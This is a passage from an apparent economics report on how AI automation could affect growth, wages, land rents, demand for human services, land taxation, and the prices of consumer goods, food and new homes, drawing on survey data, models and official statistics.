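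Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating the last ones raises output far more than automating the early ones. Suppose that production takes 100 equal tasks in fixed proportions and that automated tasks cost nothing. When the number left to people drops from 20 to 19, the same workers are spread over fewer tasks and output rises by about 5%. When it drops from two to one, output doubles. Automating one task a year would therefore raise output slowly for a long time and then very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

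In the historical pattern that Jones and Tonetti describe, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If that continued, some tasks would always be left for people, and cutting the human share of tasks from 19% to 1% would take about 170 years. Even in their slower simulation, automation is faster than this. An AI that could learn any job would take over all the remaining tasks, which would make the historical pattern a poor guide.

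The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Respondents estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To meet this standard, AI had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

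The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of later than 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Combining the experts' 80% with their median year gives a roughly 40% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050.

Even AI that reached the survey's threshold would leave bottlenecks. People could still have to do a tenth of the tasks in every office job, which would cap the gain in office output at about tenfold if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. The survey question also leaves out physical work. The cost limit matters less, because if AI keeps getting about ten times cheaper every year, as Altman estimates, AI that costs five times as much as a person would cost less than the person within a year.

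The panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on that test on May 8, before the survey closed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tracked individual forecasters and found that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Many of the same people had moved theirs later during 2025, so the dates follow the news closely in both directions.

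Bayesian Investor's date of 2030 is therefore much earlier than most of the panel's dates, and the panel was asked only about the easier, non-physical half of the problem. For tasks like rewiring a house, a date in the 2040s fits the evidence better than 2030, though the evidence would change quickly if robots began to improve as fast as software has.

### What this means for prices

In the model, the cost of a task is a machine's rental or a person's wage, divided by how much that machine or person gets done. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the price of a wholly machine-made product halves relative to hand-made ones about every 19 years. At the computer industry's 9.5 points, it halves about every seven years. The price falls faster if wages rise relative to the cost of machines, as they do when automation makes the remaining workers more productive.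 In 2021, Altman described prices halving every two years.

Most products would combine steps that machines can do with steps they can't, and prices would fall only as far as the cost of the human steps. If inspection and repair visits made up 5% of the cost of a refrigerator, its price in hours of work would stop falling at 5% of today's level until machines could do them. A night with a dementia carer would cost as many hours of work as it does today, so it would become much more expensive relative to a refrigerator.

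Whether that is a problem depends on how the payer's income grows. Someone whose wage rises with productivity can afford the carer as easily as before and has more left over for everything else. A pensioner whose income rises only with general prices can buy many more refrigerators but fewer nights of care.

The carers would do well. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they are paid more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job.

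Jones and Tonetti assume competitive markets, in which the savings from machines go to buyers. Their model has only two inputs, people and machines, and leaves out patents and land. It can therefore explain why haircuts would become more expensive relative to toasters, but not why flats in San Francisco would.

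## The case that land and human attention would stay scarce

Even machines that could do every task couldn't make more land in San Francisco or add hours to a nurse's day. Some economists therefore expect that if automation makes goods cheap, people will spend more of their money on things machines can't make more of, and the owners or providers of those things will collect much of the gain.

### When labour can be manufactured

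In economics, a fixed factor is an input whose supply cannot be increased, and land is the usual example. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) worked out what would happen to fixed factors if machines became perfect substitutes for workers.

The argument starts with a model in which output depends on labour and capital, such as buildings and equipment. A machine worker adds to labour just as a person does. Each extra one raises output but makes labour less scarce, which lowers the wage. Owners of capital gain what the existing workers lose. Over time, investors build more capital to go with the machines. If they can do so without limit, the wage can return to its old level. Workers are then no poorer in absolute terms, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

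This result changes if production needs land. Suppose an island's output depends only on land and labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and landowners receive 30% of income. The islanders build nine robots for every human worker, so ten times as much labour works the same land. Output rises about fivefold (10^0.7), and so does the total wage bill, but ten times as many workers, human and robot, share it, so each one's wage halves. With 99 robots per human worker, it falls to a quarter of its original level. Landowners' income rises in proportion to output. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that if production needs a fixed factor, human wages eventually fall and the owners of that factor take the gains.

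Modern production needs much less land than this island does, so the effect on wages could be small for a long time. Their second case matters more for housing. Here factories face no shortages and a worker's wage still buys as many goods as before, but workers have to compete for land to live on with people whose incomes have soared. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where the jobs are in the centre. Rich owners take the homes near the centre, and workers are worse off because they move further out and spend longer commuting.

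### How much of people's spending would go on land

The size of this effect depends on how readily people accept more goods in place of space. In a simple example, people consume only goods and land, and land takes 30% of their spending. The amount of land is fixed while goods become ten times more plentiful. That tenfold increase would take about 116 years at the 2% a year by which American incomes have grown, and less than seven years at the rate Altman imagined in 2021.

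When people have ten times the goods but the same amount of land, the price of land relative to goods has to rise until they are content with that mix. It rises by a factor of 10^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between land and goods. Land started at 30% of spending and goods at 70%, a ratio of 0.43. If σ is one half, the relative price of land rises 100-fold while the quantity of goods rises tenfold, so the ratio becomes 0.43 × 100 / 10 = 4.3. Land's share of all spending is then 4.3/5.3, or 81%.

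| σ | Price of land, counted in goods | Spending on land ÷ spending on goods | Land's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.14 | 12% |

Even if land's share rises to 81%, a family that owns its plot keeps it and has ten times as many goods. Tenants could end up worse off. Suppose a tenant used to earn $100 a day and spent $70 on goods and $30 on land. Pay rises to $1,000 a day, while the price of goods stays the same. At σ = 0.5, the old plot now rents for $3,000 a day. The tenant spends $811 on a plot about a quarter of the size, and the remaining $189 buys 2.7 times as many goods as before. By the measure of well-being used in this kind of model, the tenant is 27% worse off despite earning ten times as much. When σ is 1 or 2, the same tenant is much better off.

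Korinek and Stiglitz consider a harsher case, in which workers' pay doesn't rise at all, so any increase in the price of land hurts tenants, whatever the value of σ.

The 30% starting share is high for most of America. The median renter spends 31% of income on housing, and the lot is 13.7% of the price of an average new home, so land is probably nearer 4% of a typical household's spending. If land starts at 4%, a tenfold increase in goods at σ = 0.5 would raise its share to about 29%. In San Francisco, location makes up much more of the price, so the starting share is higher and the danger to tenants is greater.

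Economists mostly find that when housing prices rise, people cut back by a smaller percentage, so they spend more on housing in total (an elasticity below 1). American home prices fit this pattern. *Thinking About the Growing Housing Affordability Problem* (Gyourko, 2026) compares home prices with local household incomes in 13 metropolitan areas. In 1970, Los Angeles had the highest ratio for a median neighbourhood, at 2.21. By 2024, the ratio was 2.91 even in Detroit, 4.62 in Phoenix and more than 5 in Miami. Americans had far more goods by then, but homes cost them more years of income. Gyourko, a housing economist at the University of Pennsylvania, blames restrictions on building. That is compatible with a low elasticity, which pushes prices up only where the supply of homes can't keep up.

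However, these studies measure demand for housing, and the amount of land each home uses can vary. Ten flats on a plot that used to hold one house each use a tenth of the land. Faster transport also helps, because it brings more land within reach of the same jobs. American income per person has grown roughly twentyfold in 150 years without land coming to dominate the economy, partly because farmers learned to grow far more food per acre. Korinek and Stiglitz expect more land-saving inventions if land becomes the main constraint, because these would then earn inventors the most. If builders could stack homes cheaply and legally, the effective σ for land would be well above one half.

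Building upward couldn't create more of the best addresses, though. Part of a location's value is positional, meaning that people want it because others can't have it. Musk's idea that everyone could have a penthouse might come true for a flat's size and fittings, but a tower has only one top floor.

### Things people want from other people

The Baumol effect makes haircuts expensive because barbers can't speed up. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas argues that some human work would also keep its value because customers want a person to do it, even if a machine could do it as well. Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and live performers. A doctor would belong to it if patients paid extra to hear a diagnosis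 from a person after machines had done the tests and paperwork.

Imas's first example is coffee, which machines can already make. Starbucks automated more of the work in its cafes and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake. It now hires more baristas per store, and its chief executive says details such as handwritten notes on cups have persuaded customers to stay longer.

The wider argument rests on income elasticity, or how fast spending on something grows as people get richer. Food has a low income elasticity because people can eat only so much. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat more. As Americans got richer, they spent their extra income on factory goods and later on services. Imas expects another shift of this kind, in which AI makes manufactured goods cheap and people spend the savings on other people's time and attention.

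Either a price effect or an income effect could cause such a shift. The price effect moved spending from toasters to haircuts. The income effect would appear even if every price fell at the same rate, because richer people want a different mix of things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects explain over 75% of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services. If so, the relational sector could grow even without the Baumol effect.

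Rich households give some idea of where the extra money goes. In a 2022 government survey, the best-paid fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the worst-paid fifth. According to Imas, the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

This evidence shows that richer people buy more services, but it doesn't show that they want humans to provide them. Until recently, nobody could buy a good lesson or a nurse's visit without hiring a person. Nearly 50 million Americans work in these sectors, but that figure doesn't show how many of their customers want a human either. Some value the person, and others would happily take a machine that did the job properly.

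Imas and Kristóf Madarász tested whether people want a thing more because others can't have it. Participants were anonymous, so they could not show off what they had bought. They were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of people would be unable to buy it.

Imas then ran a similar test with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money on art prints. They told participants whether a person had made the print or AI had been involved, and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers regard anything AI has made as easy to reproduce, however many copies exist.

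The size of the AI figure is in doubt. Imas said on Patel's podcast, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that whether there was one copy or 500 made "no difference" to what people paid for the AI print. Both versions support the claim that exclusivity matters more for human work, but they differ on whether it adds any value to AI work.

More evidence supports the preference for human work itself. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to. The penalty persisted when the researchers tried several ways of reducing it. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people rated the creative value of a picture labelled as human-made higher when they saw it beside pictures labelled as AI-made than when all the pictures were labelled as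 human-made.

Art and writing are favourable cases for Imas's argument, since buyers often care who made them. It is much less clear that people would pay 44% more for a human tax adviser. The whole argument also depends on what share of a household's budget would go to human work, and a bid for one print is little evidence of that.

### New things for machines to make

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) is an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, who agrees that some people will always prefer human work but doubts that it will take up much of their spending. He begins with a case that favours Imas. Suppose that machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human performances at most 1, and that each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Performances stay at one unit per person, because a person has only so much time to perform.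 The share of spending that goes on them is then:

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human performances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, and they pay nearly all their money to performers. They do this because performances are the only thing they still want more of, even though nobody in the example likes them very much.

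Trammell thinks this leaves out invention. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who notice that the country is getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, while a song takes as long to sing as ever. By the same reasoning, they could predict that Mongolians would one day spend almost all their income on singers. A thousand years later, that share is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of extra horses could replace. AI could design new products too, and each would give people another machine-made thing to spend money on.

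Soft drinks are a smaller example. Coca-Cola's original recipe has had a unique identity and strong legal protection for decades, but its share of American soda sales still fell from more than half in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

Both sides cite the economist Joachim Hubmer. He found that at any given time richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labour, as Imas would predict. But as the country got richer, labour's share of income fell, because firms kept finding new uses for machines. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argued that what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are as rich, because by then there will be new things to buy.

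Imas answers that factories drove out artisans because most households could afford only factory goods. Once those goods cost almost nothing, people could return to handmade ones. Trammell replies that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. That is a good answer for singers, but we can't use history to settle the question for nurses and teachers, because no machine has ever been able to replace them.

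Time is also a problem for Imas's argument. Watching a play takes an evening, and as other ways of spending the evening improve, the play has to be better to be worth it. Trammell notes that people spend more in total on films than on live theatre, even though a theatre ticket often costs more. Passengers could choose a self-driving taxi with a robot to carry the bags even if a human driver charged nothing. But Trammell grants that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although the computers are better.

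He lists other things that might absorb the money instead. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are as fixed in supply as human hours. Armies, lawyers and advertisers could keep spending without limit, because each side needs to outdo the other. People might also never tire of buying extra years of life. If medicine could provide them, spending would go to machine-made treatments as well as to human care.

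Personal attention is limited whichever side of this argument is right. Every hour of one-to-one care that one person receives is an hour that another person gives. If everyone in a town were to receive three hours a day, they would also have to give three hours a day on average. Rich people could buy more only if others received less or gave more. A larger economy can give nurses better equipment, but it can't give everyone a private nurse around the clock.

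### What data would decide it

On Patel's podcast, Imas said economists lack the data to choose between these forecasts, and called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to collect it. He proposed offering people two versions of the same service, one fully automated and one with a single human step, and measuring how much more they would pay for the second. Repeating this for medicine, teaching, law and restaurants would show how far the relational sector extends. Economists would also need to know how spending on each service changes as its price falls and as incomes rise.

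Trammell's argument depends on how quickly people find new uses for machines. Recent computing prices suggest this can happen fast. Computing's share of business income had fallen since about 2000, but then AI created a new use for chips. By the time of the podcast, according to Patel, renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. It is unknown whether household spending would follow the same pattern, and Patel pointed out that nobody can survey demand for products that don't exist yet.

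Robotaxis may give the first useful evidence outside art, because passengers can already choose between a human driver and a machine that does the whole job. So far the evidence favours Trammell on goods and entertainment. There is too little to favour either view on care and teaching, where the answer matters most to the people who need those services.

### Taxing the land

Land rent is easier to share out than human attention. Altman's 2021 proposal to tax companies and private land annually was partly meant for a world in which more of the gains went to land. Economists have recommended taxing land at least since Henry George published *Progress and Poverty* in 1879, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

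Suppose the city charges a tax of $150 a day on the plot under the station kiosk, whose landlord can charge $200 a day extra for the location. The landlord can't pass the tax on, because a tenant charged more than $200 extra would do better to move. Leaving the plot empty wouldn't help, since the tax would still be due, and neither would selling it, since a buyer would pay less because of the tax. So the kiosk stays open at the same rent, and the city collects $150 a day. Taxing buildings instead would lead some owners not to build.

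The tax therefore doesn't lower rents, and it helps tenants only if the government gives them the money. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, land earned $3,000 a day for each person. If the government took all of it and paid everyone an equal share, the tenant's income would rise from $1,000 a day to $4,000, enough for a plot slightly larger than the original one and nearly eleven times as many goods. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude more generally that automation can leave everyone better off if the government can tax fixed factors in this way.

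Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think land taxes would become more useful as wages shrank as a share of income, because governments now rely heavily on taxing wages and would lose some of that revenue. Unlike taxes on factories and robots, taxes on unimproved land don't discourage investment. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that land taxes can raise only limited revenue in today's economy, and that pure rent is difficult to separate from other income.

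Gyourko wants to tax land much more than buildings for another reason, to get more homes built. Suppose two identical $400,000 houses stand on different lots in the same suburb, one on an acre worth $800,000 and the other on an eighth of an acre worth $100,000. An ordinary property tax of 1% charges the first owner $12,000 a year and the second $5,000. A tax on land alone that raised the same $17,000 would charge them about $15,100 and $1,900. Under the ordinary tax, adding another $400,000 house to the large lot raises the owner's bill by $4,000 a year. Under the land tax the bill stays the same, so the owner has more reason to build, provided the council permits it.

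In practice a tax office would have to value land separately from whatever stands on it. In a built-up city, few empty plots are sold that could serve as a comparison. Part of a plot's value also comes from permission to build, which a council can grant or withdraw. If the office set the land value too high, it would tax the building too, and if it set it too low, it would miss some of the rent. Korinek and Lockwood expect a consumption tax to become the main source of revenue as wages lose importance. It would tax land rent when landowners spend it, with no need to value the land. A 50% tax on purchases takes a third of whatever income people spend, whether it came from land or from work. But this tax wouldn't encourage the owner of the large lot to build a second house.

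The greater obstacle to a land tax is the loss it would impose on current owners. A plot that earns $10,000 a year is worth $200,000 to a buyer who wants a 5% return. A land tax of $5,000 a year would cut its value to $100,000 as soon as people expected the tax to last. A family that had borrowed $150,000 to buy the plot would then owe more than it was worth, while someone who had sold the year before would lose nothing. Gyourko thinks the idea is sound, but he considers it unfair to change the rules at short notice and recommends a long phase-in.

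A government could instead tax only future gains. In the slides *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek (2021) gives rises in land prices as an example of a windfall that a government can tax without affecting supply. An owner who paid $200,000 would be taxed only on the increase above that amount. This tax is fairer to people who bought before anyone expected AI to raise prices. It is less fair to recent buyers in San Francisco, some of whom have probably already paid for gains they expect AI to bring.

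Even a well-designed land tax would need homeowners' votes. Many homeowners dislike density, according to Gyourko, and the tax would charge them more for the large lots that keep density low.

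## How far the prices of consumer goods could fall

Manufactured goods take up little land, and few buyers mind whether a person or a machine made them, so they should be the easiest things to make abundant. Some have already become much cheaper. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026) uses official data to compare American prices in 2000 with those in September 2025. Average hourly wages rose by 131% over almost the same period, according to Human Progress' *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry’s “Chart of the Century”*. Together, the two sources give the change in each price in dollars, relative to prices in general, and in hours of work:

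| | Dollars | Relative to all prices | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −98% | −99% | −99% |
| Toys | −74% | −86% | −89% |
| Clothing | +2% | −47% | −56% |
| Furniture | +9% | −43% | −53% |
| Cars | +25% | −35% | −46% |
| Food and drink | +104% | +6% | −12% |
| All items | +92% | 0% | −17% |

The last column applies to people whose pay kept up with the average. For them, the price of a television halved about every four years. That was the largest fall in the chart, but only half as fast as the one Altman imagined in 2021 for the price of everything. The price of clothing took more than twenty years to halve.

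### Why televisions got cheap and food did not

A 50-inch television cost $1,100 in a Black Friday sale in 2001 and costs less than $200 now, according to Slashdot's *How Did TVs Get So Cheap?*, a summary of an essay by Brian Potter. Potter attributes most of the fall to larger sheets of glass. Factories coat each sheet with semiconductor material and then cut it into screens, so a larger sheet yields more screens per pass through the machines. TechSpot, which also summarised the essay, adds that cheap brands have been catching up with the famous ones.

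The sale price of televisions fell by about 82%, while the official index fell by 98% because it adjusts for changes in size and quality. Sherwood News quotes an official example in which a 75-cent candy bar shrinks from 1.5 ounces to one. The sticker price hasn't changed, but the index records a 50% increase because the buyer gets less chocolate for the money. When a sharper television replaces an older one at the same price, the index records a fall.

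The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, reports that these adjustments have had a rather small effect for televisions, though some people suspect that they exaggerate the decline. A researcher's index that followed only identical models, with no adjustments, fell about 1.4 points a year faster than the official one. The 98% is a fair measure of how much more television a dollar buys, but it overstates how much less families spend, because many of them used the saving to buy a bigger screen.

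Trade did more than automation to lower the prices of clothing and toys. People at sewing machines still make most clothes, but they now usually work in countries where wages are much lower than in the United States. Moving the work abroad lowered prices without removing much of the labour. Companies can make this saving only once, unless they keep finding places with even lower wages.

Food had less of both advantages. Farms mechanised long ago, and most of what Americans now pay for food goes to people who process, sell, cook and serve it.

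### What a television and a meal are made of

In March 2026 a 55-inch television from the Chinese company TCL sold for $230 to $280, according to Money Digest's *How TCL TVs Stay So Cheap*. The screen panel makes up 40–50% of a television's manufacturing cost, according to the electronics trade site I-Connect007. As an illustration, if a $250 set costs $180 to make and the other $70 goes to shipping, the shop, advertising and profit, the panel would cost $72 to $90. Chips, the casing, the power supply and final assembly would account for the rest of the $180.

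Robots could take over the assembly, load trucks and run the warehouse. The panel's cost would be harder to cut this way, because much of it is glass, chemicals, electricity and very expensive equipment. AI could design better production lines and save engineers' time. It could also make advertisements for almost nothing, though brands might not spend any less on advertising.

Part of a product's price can be for the brand, and robots wouldn't lower that part. A 55-inch Sony TV costs $600 to $700, more than twice as much as the TCL, partly because it has a better picture and partly because of the name.

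The US Department of Agriculture publishes an annual breakdown of what consumers spend on domestically produced food. The figures here are for 2024 and come from two publications by its Economic Research Service, *Food Dollar* (2026) and *Many industry groups contribute value to the U.S. food system*.

| Where a dollar spent on food goes | Cents | Work that AI and robots could take over |
|---|---|---|
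| Restaurants and other food services | 38.6 | Cooking, serving, cleaning |
| Food processing | 16.1 | Cutting, packing, inspection |
| Shops | 13.8 | Stocking shelves, checkout |
| Farms | 6.7 | Picking, milking, driving tractors |
| Wholesalers | 6.3 | Warehouse work |
| Suppliers of seed, feed and other farm inputs | 3.0 | Factory and sales work |
| Transport, energy, finance and the rest | 15.5 | Driving, office work |

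If farms charged nothing for their work or land and took no profit, food prices would fall by less than 7%. Altman's bet that food will be cheaper within a decade therefore depends mostly on lower costs in kitchens, shops and processing plants.

The department also divides the same dollar by who receives it. Pay and benefits account for 54.1 cents, property income such as rent, interest and profit for 32.7, taxes for 7.2, and imported inputs for the remaining 6. The labour share is 59.1 cents for restaurant meals and 47.1 cents for groceries. If labour were free at every stage and buyers got the whole saving, restaurant meals would cost about 59% less and groceries about 47% less. Restaurant prices might fall by less than that, because some diners would pay extra for a human waiter.

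### The labour hidden in machines and materials

A factory's own wage bill leaves out much of the labour in its products. In 2000, American makers of computers and electronics spent 33 cents of every dollar of costs on their own workers, according to official data republished by the St. Louis Fed (FRED, *Computer and Electronic Products*, 2025). Buildings and equipment took 16 cents. The other 51 cents went on purchases such as components, chemicals, electricity and business services, whose suppliers also had workers to pay.

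Network-adjusted shares trace these purchases back along the supply chain and assign each payment either to people or to capital. On Patel's podcast, Trammell said that capital's network-adjusted share of American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50%. These are some of the most heavily automated products in the economy, yet about half of what buyers pay for them goes to people along the supply chain. Trammell concludes that nothing has yet been completely automated in this sense.

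In *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*, Samuels and Senel (2026), two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, did a similar calculation for everything consumers buy, including services. They found that from 1997 to 2023 an average of 48 cents of each dollar went to labour, 41 cents to capital and 11 cents to imports. Their method counts income from machines as capital, even though people built the machines, so it probably understates how much human work goes into a product. But their capital share also includes taxes, land and profit, none of which robots would remove.

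Researchers have found that furniture makers, textile mills and trucking firms rely more on workers without college degrees than their suppliers do. Robots in factories and trucks would therefore cut a larger share of costs in these industries than in electronics, where the labour is spread along the supply chain.

Any human work still needed to supply a product, such as inspecting a refrigerator, keeps its price from falling below the wages for that work. If half the price of a $250 television is wages at $25 an hour, a buyer on the same wage has to work at least five hours to pay for it, even if everything else that goes into it becomes free. Once machines do all the work, wages no longer limit how far the price can fall.

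The price would then depend on energy, minerals, land, patents and the return that owners expect on their machines. That return could shrink too, because machines would be making the machines. Forethought points out that the price of equipment has already fallen relative to that of consumer goods in recent decades. All the money that buyers still paid would go to the owners of machines and resources rather than to workers.

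### What robots can do now

In late 2026, automated factories work best when every item arrives in the same place and position. Robots are much worse at jobs that vary, such as the household tests that the Physical Intelligence robot failed about half the time.

A robot that works more slowly than a person can still be cheaper. Binder's $30,000 robot costs about $1.14 an hour over three years. If it is four to ten times slower than a person, as the Physical Intelligence robot mostly was, it costs $4.60 to $11.40 to do an hour's worth of human work, before electricity, repairs and the wages of whoever deals with its mistakes. That is still well below Binder's $30 an hour for a person. But a garment worker abroad might earn $2 an hour, which is less than the slow robot costs. Even a robot as fast as a person would save only 86 cents an hour. Cheap clothes could therefore be among the last goods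 to benefit, although making them takes a lot of human work.

Homes are harder for robots to work in than factories. Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because engineers designed it for human hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill and pull the trigger if the drill is built into its arm. Warehouses can also be rebuilt around robots. The household test probably understates what the same technology could do in a purpose-built plant, but it doesn't show by how much.

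The driving part of delivery is closer to automation, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. But a parcel van's driver also has to find the right door and carry the parcel up any stairs.

### What could hold prices up

Energy goes into every product, and its price can jump for reasons unrelated to labour. Petrol cost 37.4% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Such increases raise the cost of moving goods, even in driverless trucks. But the effect on other prices can be modest. In the year to April 2026, energy prices rose by 17.9%, while food prices rose by 3.2%, slightly less than prices in general, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

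Between March and October 2026, household electricity prices rose by 2.7% after seasonal adjustment, compared with 2.2% for all prices. So far, the national average shows little sign that demand from AI data centres is pushing up household bills, though it could hide larger increases near the biggest ones. There is no figure for the full year, because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau from collecting data in October 2025.

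The companies that make memory chips for televisions can also sell to owners of AI servers, who pay more. I-Connect007 reported in early 2026 that memory prices had been rising since the second half of 2025, and that contract prices for a type widely used in 4K televisions had more than quadrupled. Panel prices also rose in January, and television brands ordered early because they expected further increases.

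This has begun to reach shops. Prices of video and audio products, including televisions, were 4.5% higher in February 2026 than a year before and 2.0% higher in May, according to FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). Computer prices fell by 96% between the end of 1997 and August 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but rose by 3.2% between November 2025 and March 2026, according to FRED's *Computers, Peripherals, and Smart Home Assistants in U.S. City Average* (2026).

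These increases are small compared with the quadrupling in memory prices because memory is a small part of what each product costs to make. If the memory in a $250 television goes from $5 to $20, and the maker passes on the full increase, the television costs 6% more. Chip makers can also build new factories, though that takes years, and AI companies may want the extra output too.

Patel claims that an Nvidia H100, an AI chip, rents for more than it did three years ago, which would suggest that AI can keep chip prices high. He said this is because an hour on the same chip produces more valuable work as AI models get smarter. He called the rise in rents a famous fact but gave no figures, so his claim is much weaker evidence than the memory prices. Trammell said a pessimist might describe the older pattern as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people kept running out of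 uses for it. If new uses for AI keep appearing, chips for cars and washing machines will stay more expensive than they would otherwise be.

Something similar happened with oil. Trammell notes that people first used it in lamps, then in cars, jet engines and plastics. Oil's share of the economy rose even as production grew a thousandfold. Mining is a small part of American output, so minerals are unlikely to determine the price of most goods soon. But American output excludes the minerals other countries mine and use in goods they sell to Americans, and minerals' share of costs would grow as labour costs disappeared.

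Tariffs add to prices, but most are percentages, so the amount they add falls as goods get cheaper. A 20% tariff on a television that costs $150 at the border adds $30. If robots cut the border price to $30, the tariff adds $6. A tariff does more harm when it keeps out the country with the best robots, because buyers then pay what a less efficient producer charges. But robots would also make low wages less important in deciding where to build factories, so more goods could be made near their customers.

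### What a household would save

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). These are the main categories that consist mostly of goods:

| | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Groceries | $6,491 |
| Cars and other vehicles | $5,023 |
| Petrol and other fuels | $2,503 |
| Furniture, appliances and other equipment | $2,355 |
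| Clothing | $2,010 |
| Housekeeping supplies | $844 |
| Total | $19,226 |

These goods make up 23.5% of the household's spending. If free labour halved their prices, the household would save about $9,600 a year, or 12% of what it spends. Half is roughly right for groceries and electronics but probably too much for petrol. If full automation cut the prices by 90%, the household would save about $17,300 a year, or 21%.

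The list leaves out televisions and toys, which the survey counts as entertainment along with tickets and other services. Including all $4,084 of entertainment would raise the total to 28% of spending. The household also spent $4,142 on restaurant meals, and free labour could save it up to about $2,450 of that.

Cheap goods would matter most to the poorest households. The fifth with the lowest incomes earned an average of $18,125 before tax and spent $37,935, with many drawing on savings or borrowing. If they divided their spending like everyone else, a 90% fall in the price of goods would save them about $8,000 a year, or 44% of their income. The actual saving would probably be larger, because poorer people spend a larger share of their money on food.

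If goods became nearly free, the average household would save about as much as it now spends on shelter. It spent $17,626 on shelter in 2025, 8% more than in 2024.

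## Whether machines could make homes cheap to build

Most of a house's parts come from factories, but workers still put them together by hand, outdoors, where the house will stand. Machines might do that work much more cheaply, but whether buyers would save money also depends on the land and the rules for building on it.

### Where the money goes

Lynch (2025), in *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024*, gives the details behind the NAHB survey that put construction at 64.4% of the price of a new single-family home:

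| | Cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Finished lot | $91,057 | 13.7% |
| Site work, design and fees | $32,719 | 4.9% |
| Foundations | $44,748 | 6.7% |
| Framing | $70,982 | 10.7% |
| Outside walls, roofing, windows and doors | $57,510 | 8.6% |
| Plumbing, wiring, heating and cooling | $82,319 | 12.4% |
| Interior finishes | $103,391 | 15.5% |
| Driveway, landscaping and other final steps | $27,710 | 4.2% |
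| Other construction | $8,835 | 1.3% |
| Builder's overhead | $38,248 | 5.7% |
| Sales commission and marketing | $24,588 | 3.7% |
| Financing | $10,220 | 1.5% |
| Profit | $72,971 | 11.0% |
| Total | $665,298 | 100% |

These shares are rough. NAHB wrote to 4,000 builders and got usable answers from 41, whose homes cost much more than the average new home. Framing fell from 20.5% of construction cost in the 2022 survey to 16.6% in this one, perhaps only because different builders replied.

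The survey divides construction into 36 items. Framing the house and its roof is the largest, at 11.6% of construction cost, followed by excavation and concrete for the foundations at 10%. No other item exceeds 6.4%, so a machine that does one job perfectly saves little. Hanging and finishing drywall costs $13,962. If half of that is labour, a free drywall robot would take about 1% off the price of the home. An AI that replaced the architect and engineer would also save about 1%.

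If robots did all the framing, foundations, roofing, outside walls, insulation, drywall, painting and flooring for free, the price of a home would fall by about 15%, assuming labour is half the cost of each job. Further labour savings would have to come from electricians, plumbers, cabinet fitters and a dozen smaller trades. Permit, impact, water and sewer fees add $20,267, or 3% of the price, whether people or robots do the work.

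### More than a century of homes per worker

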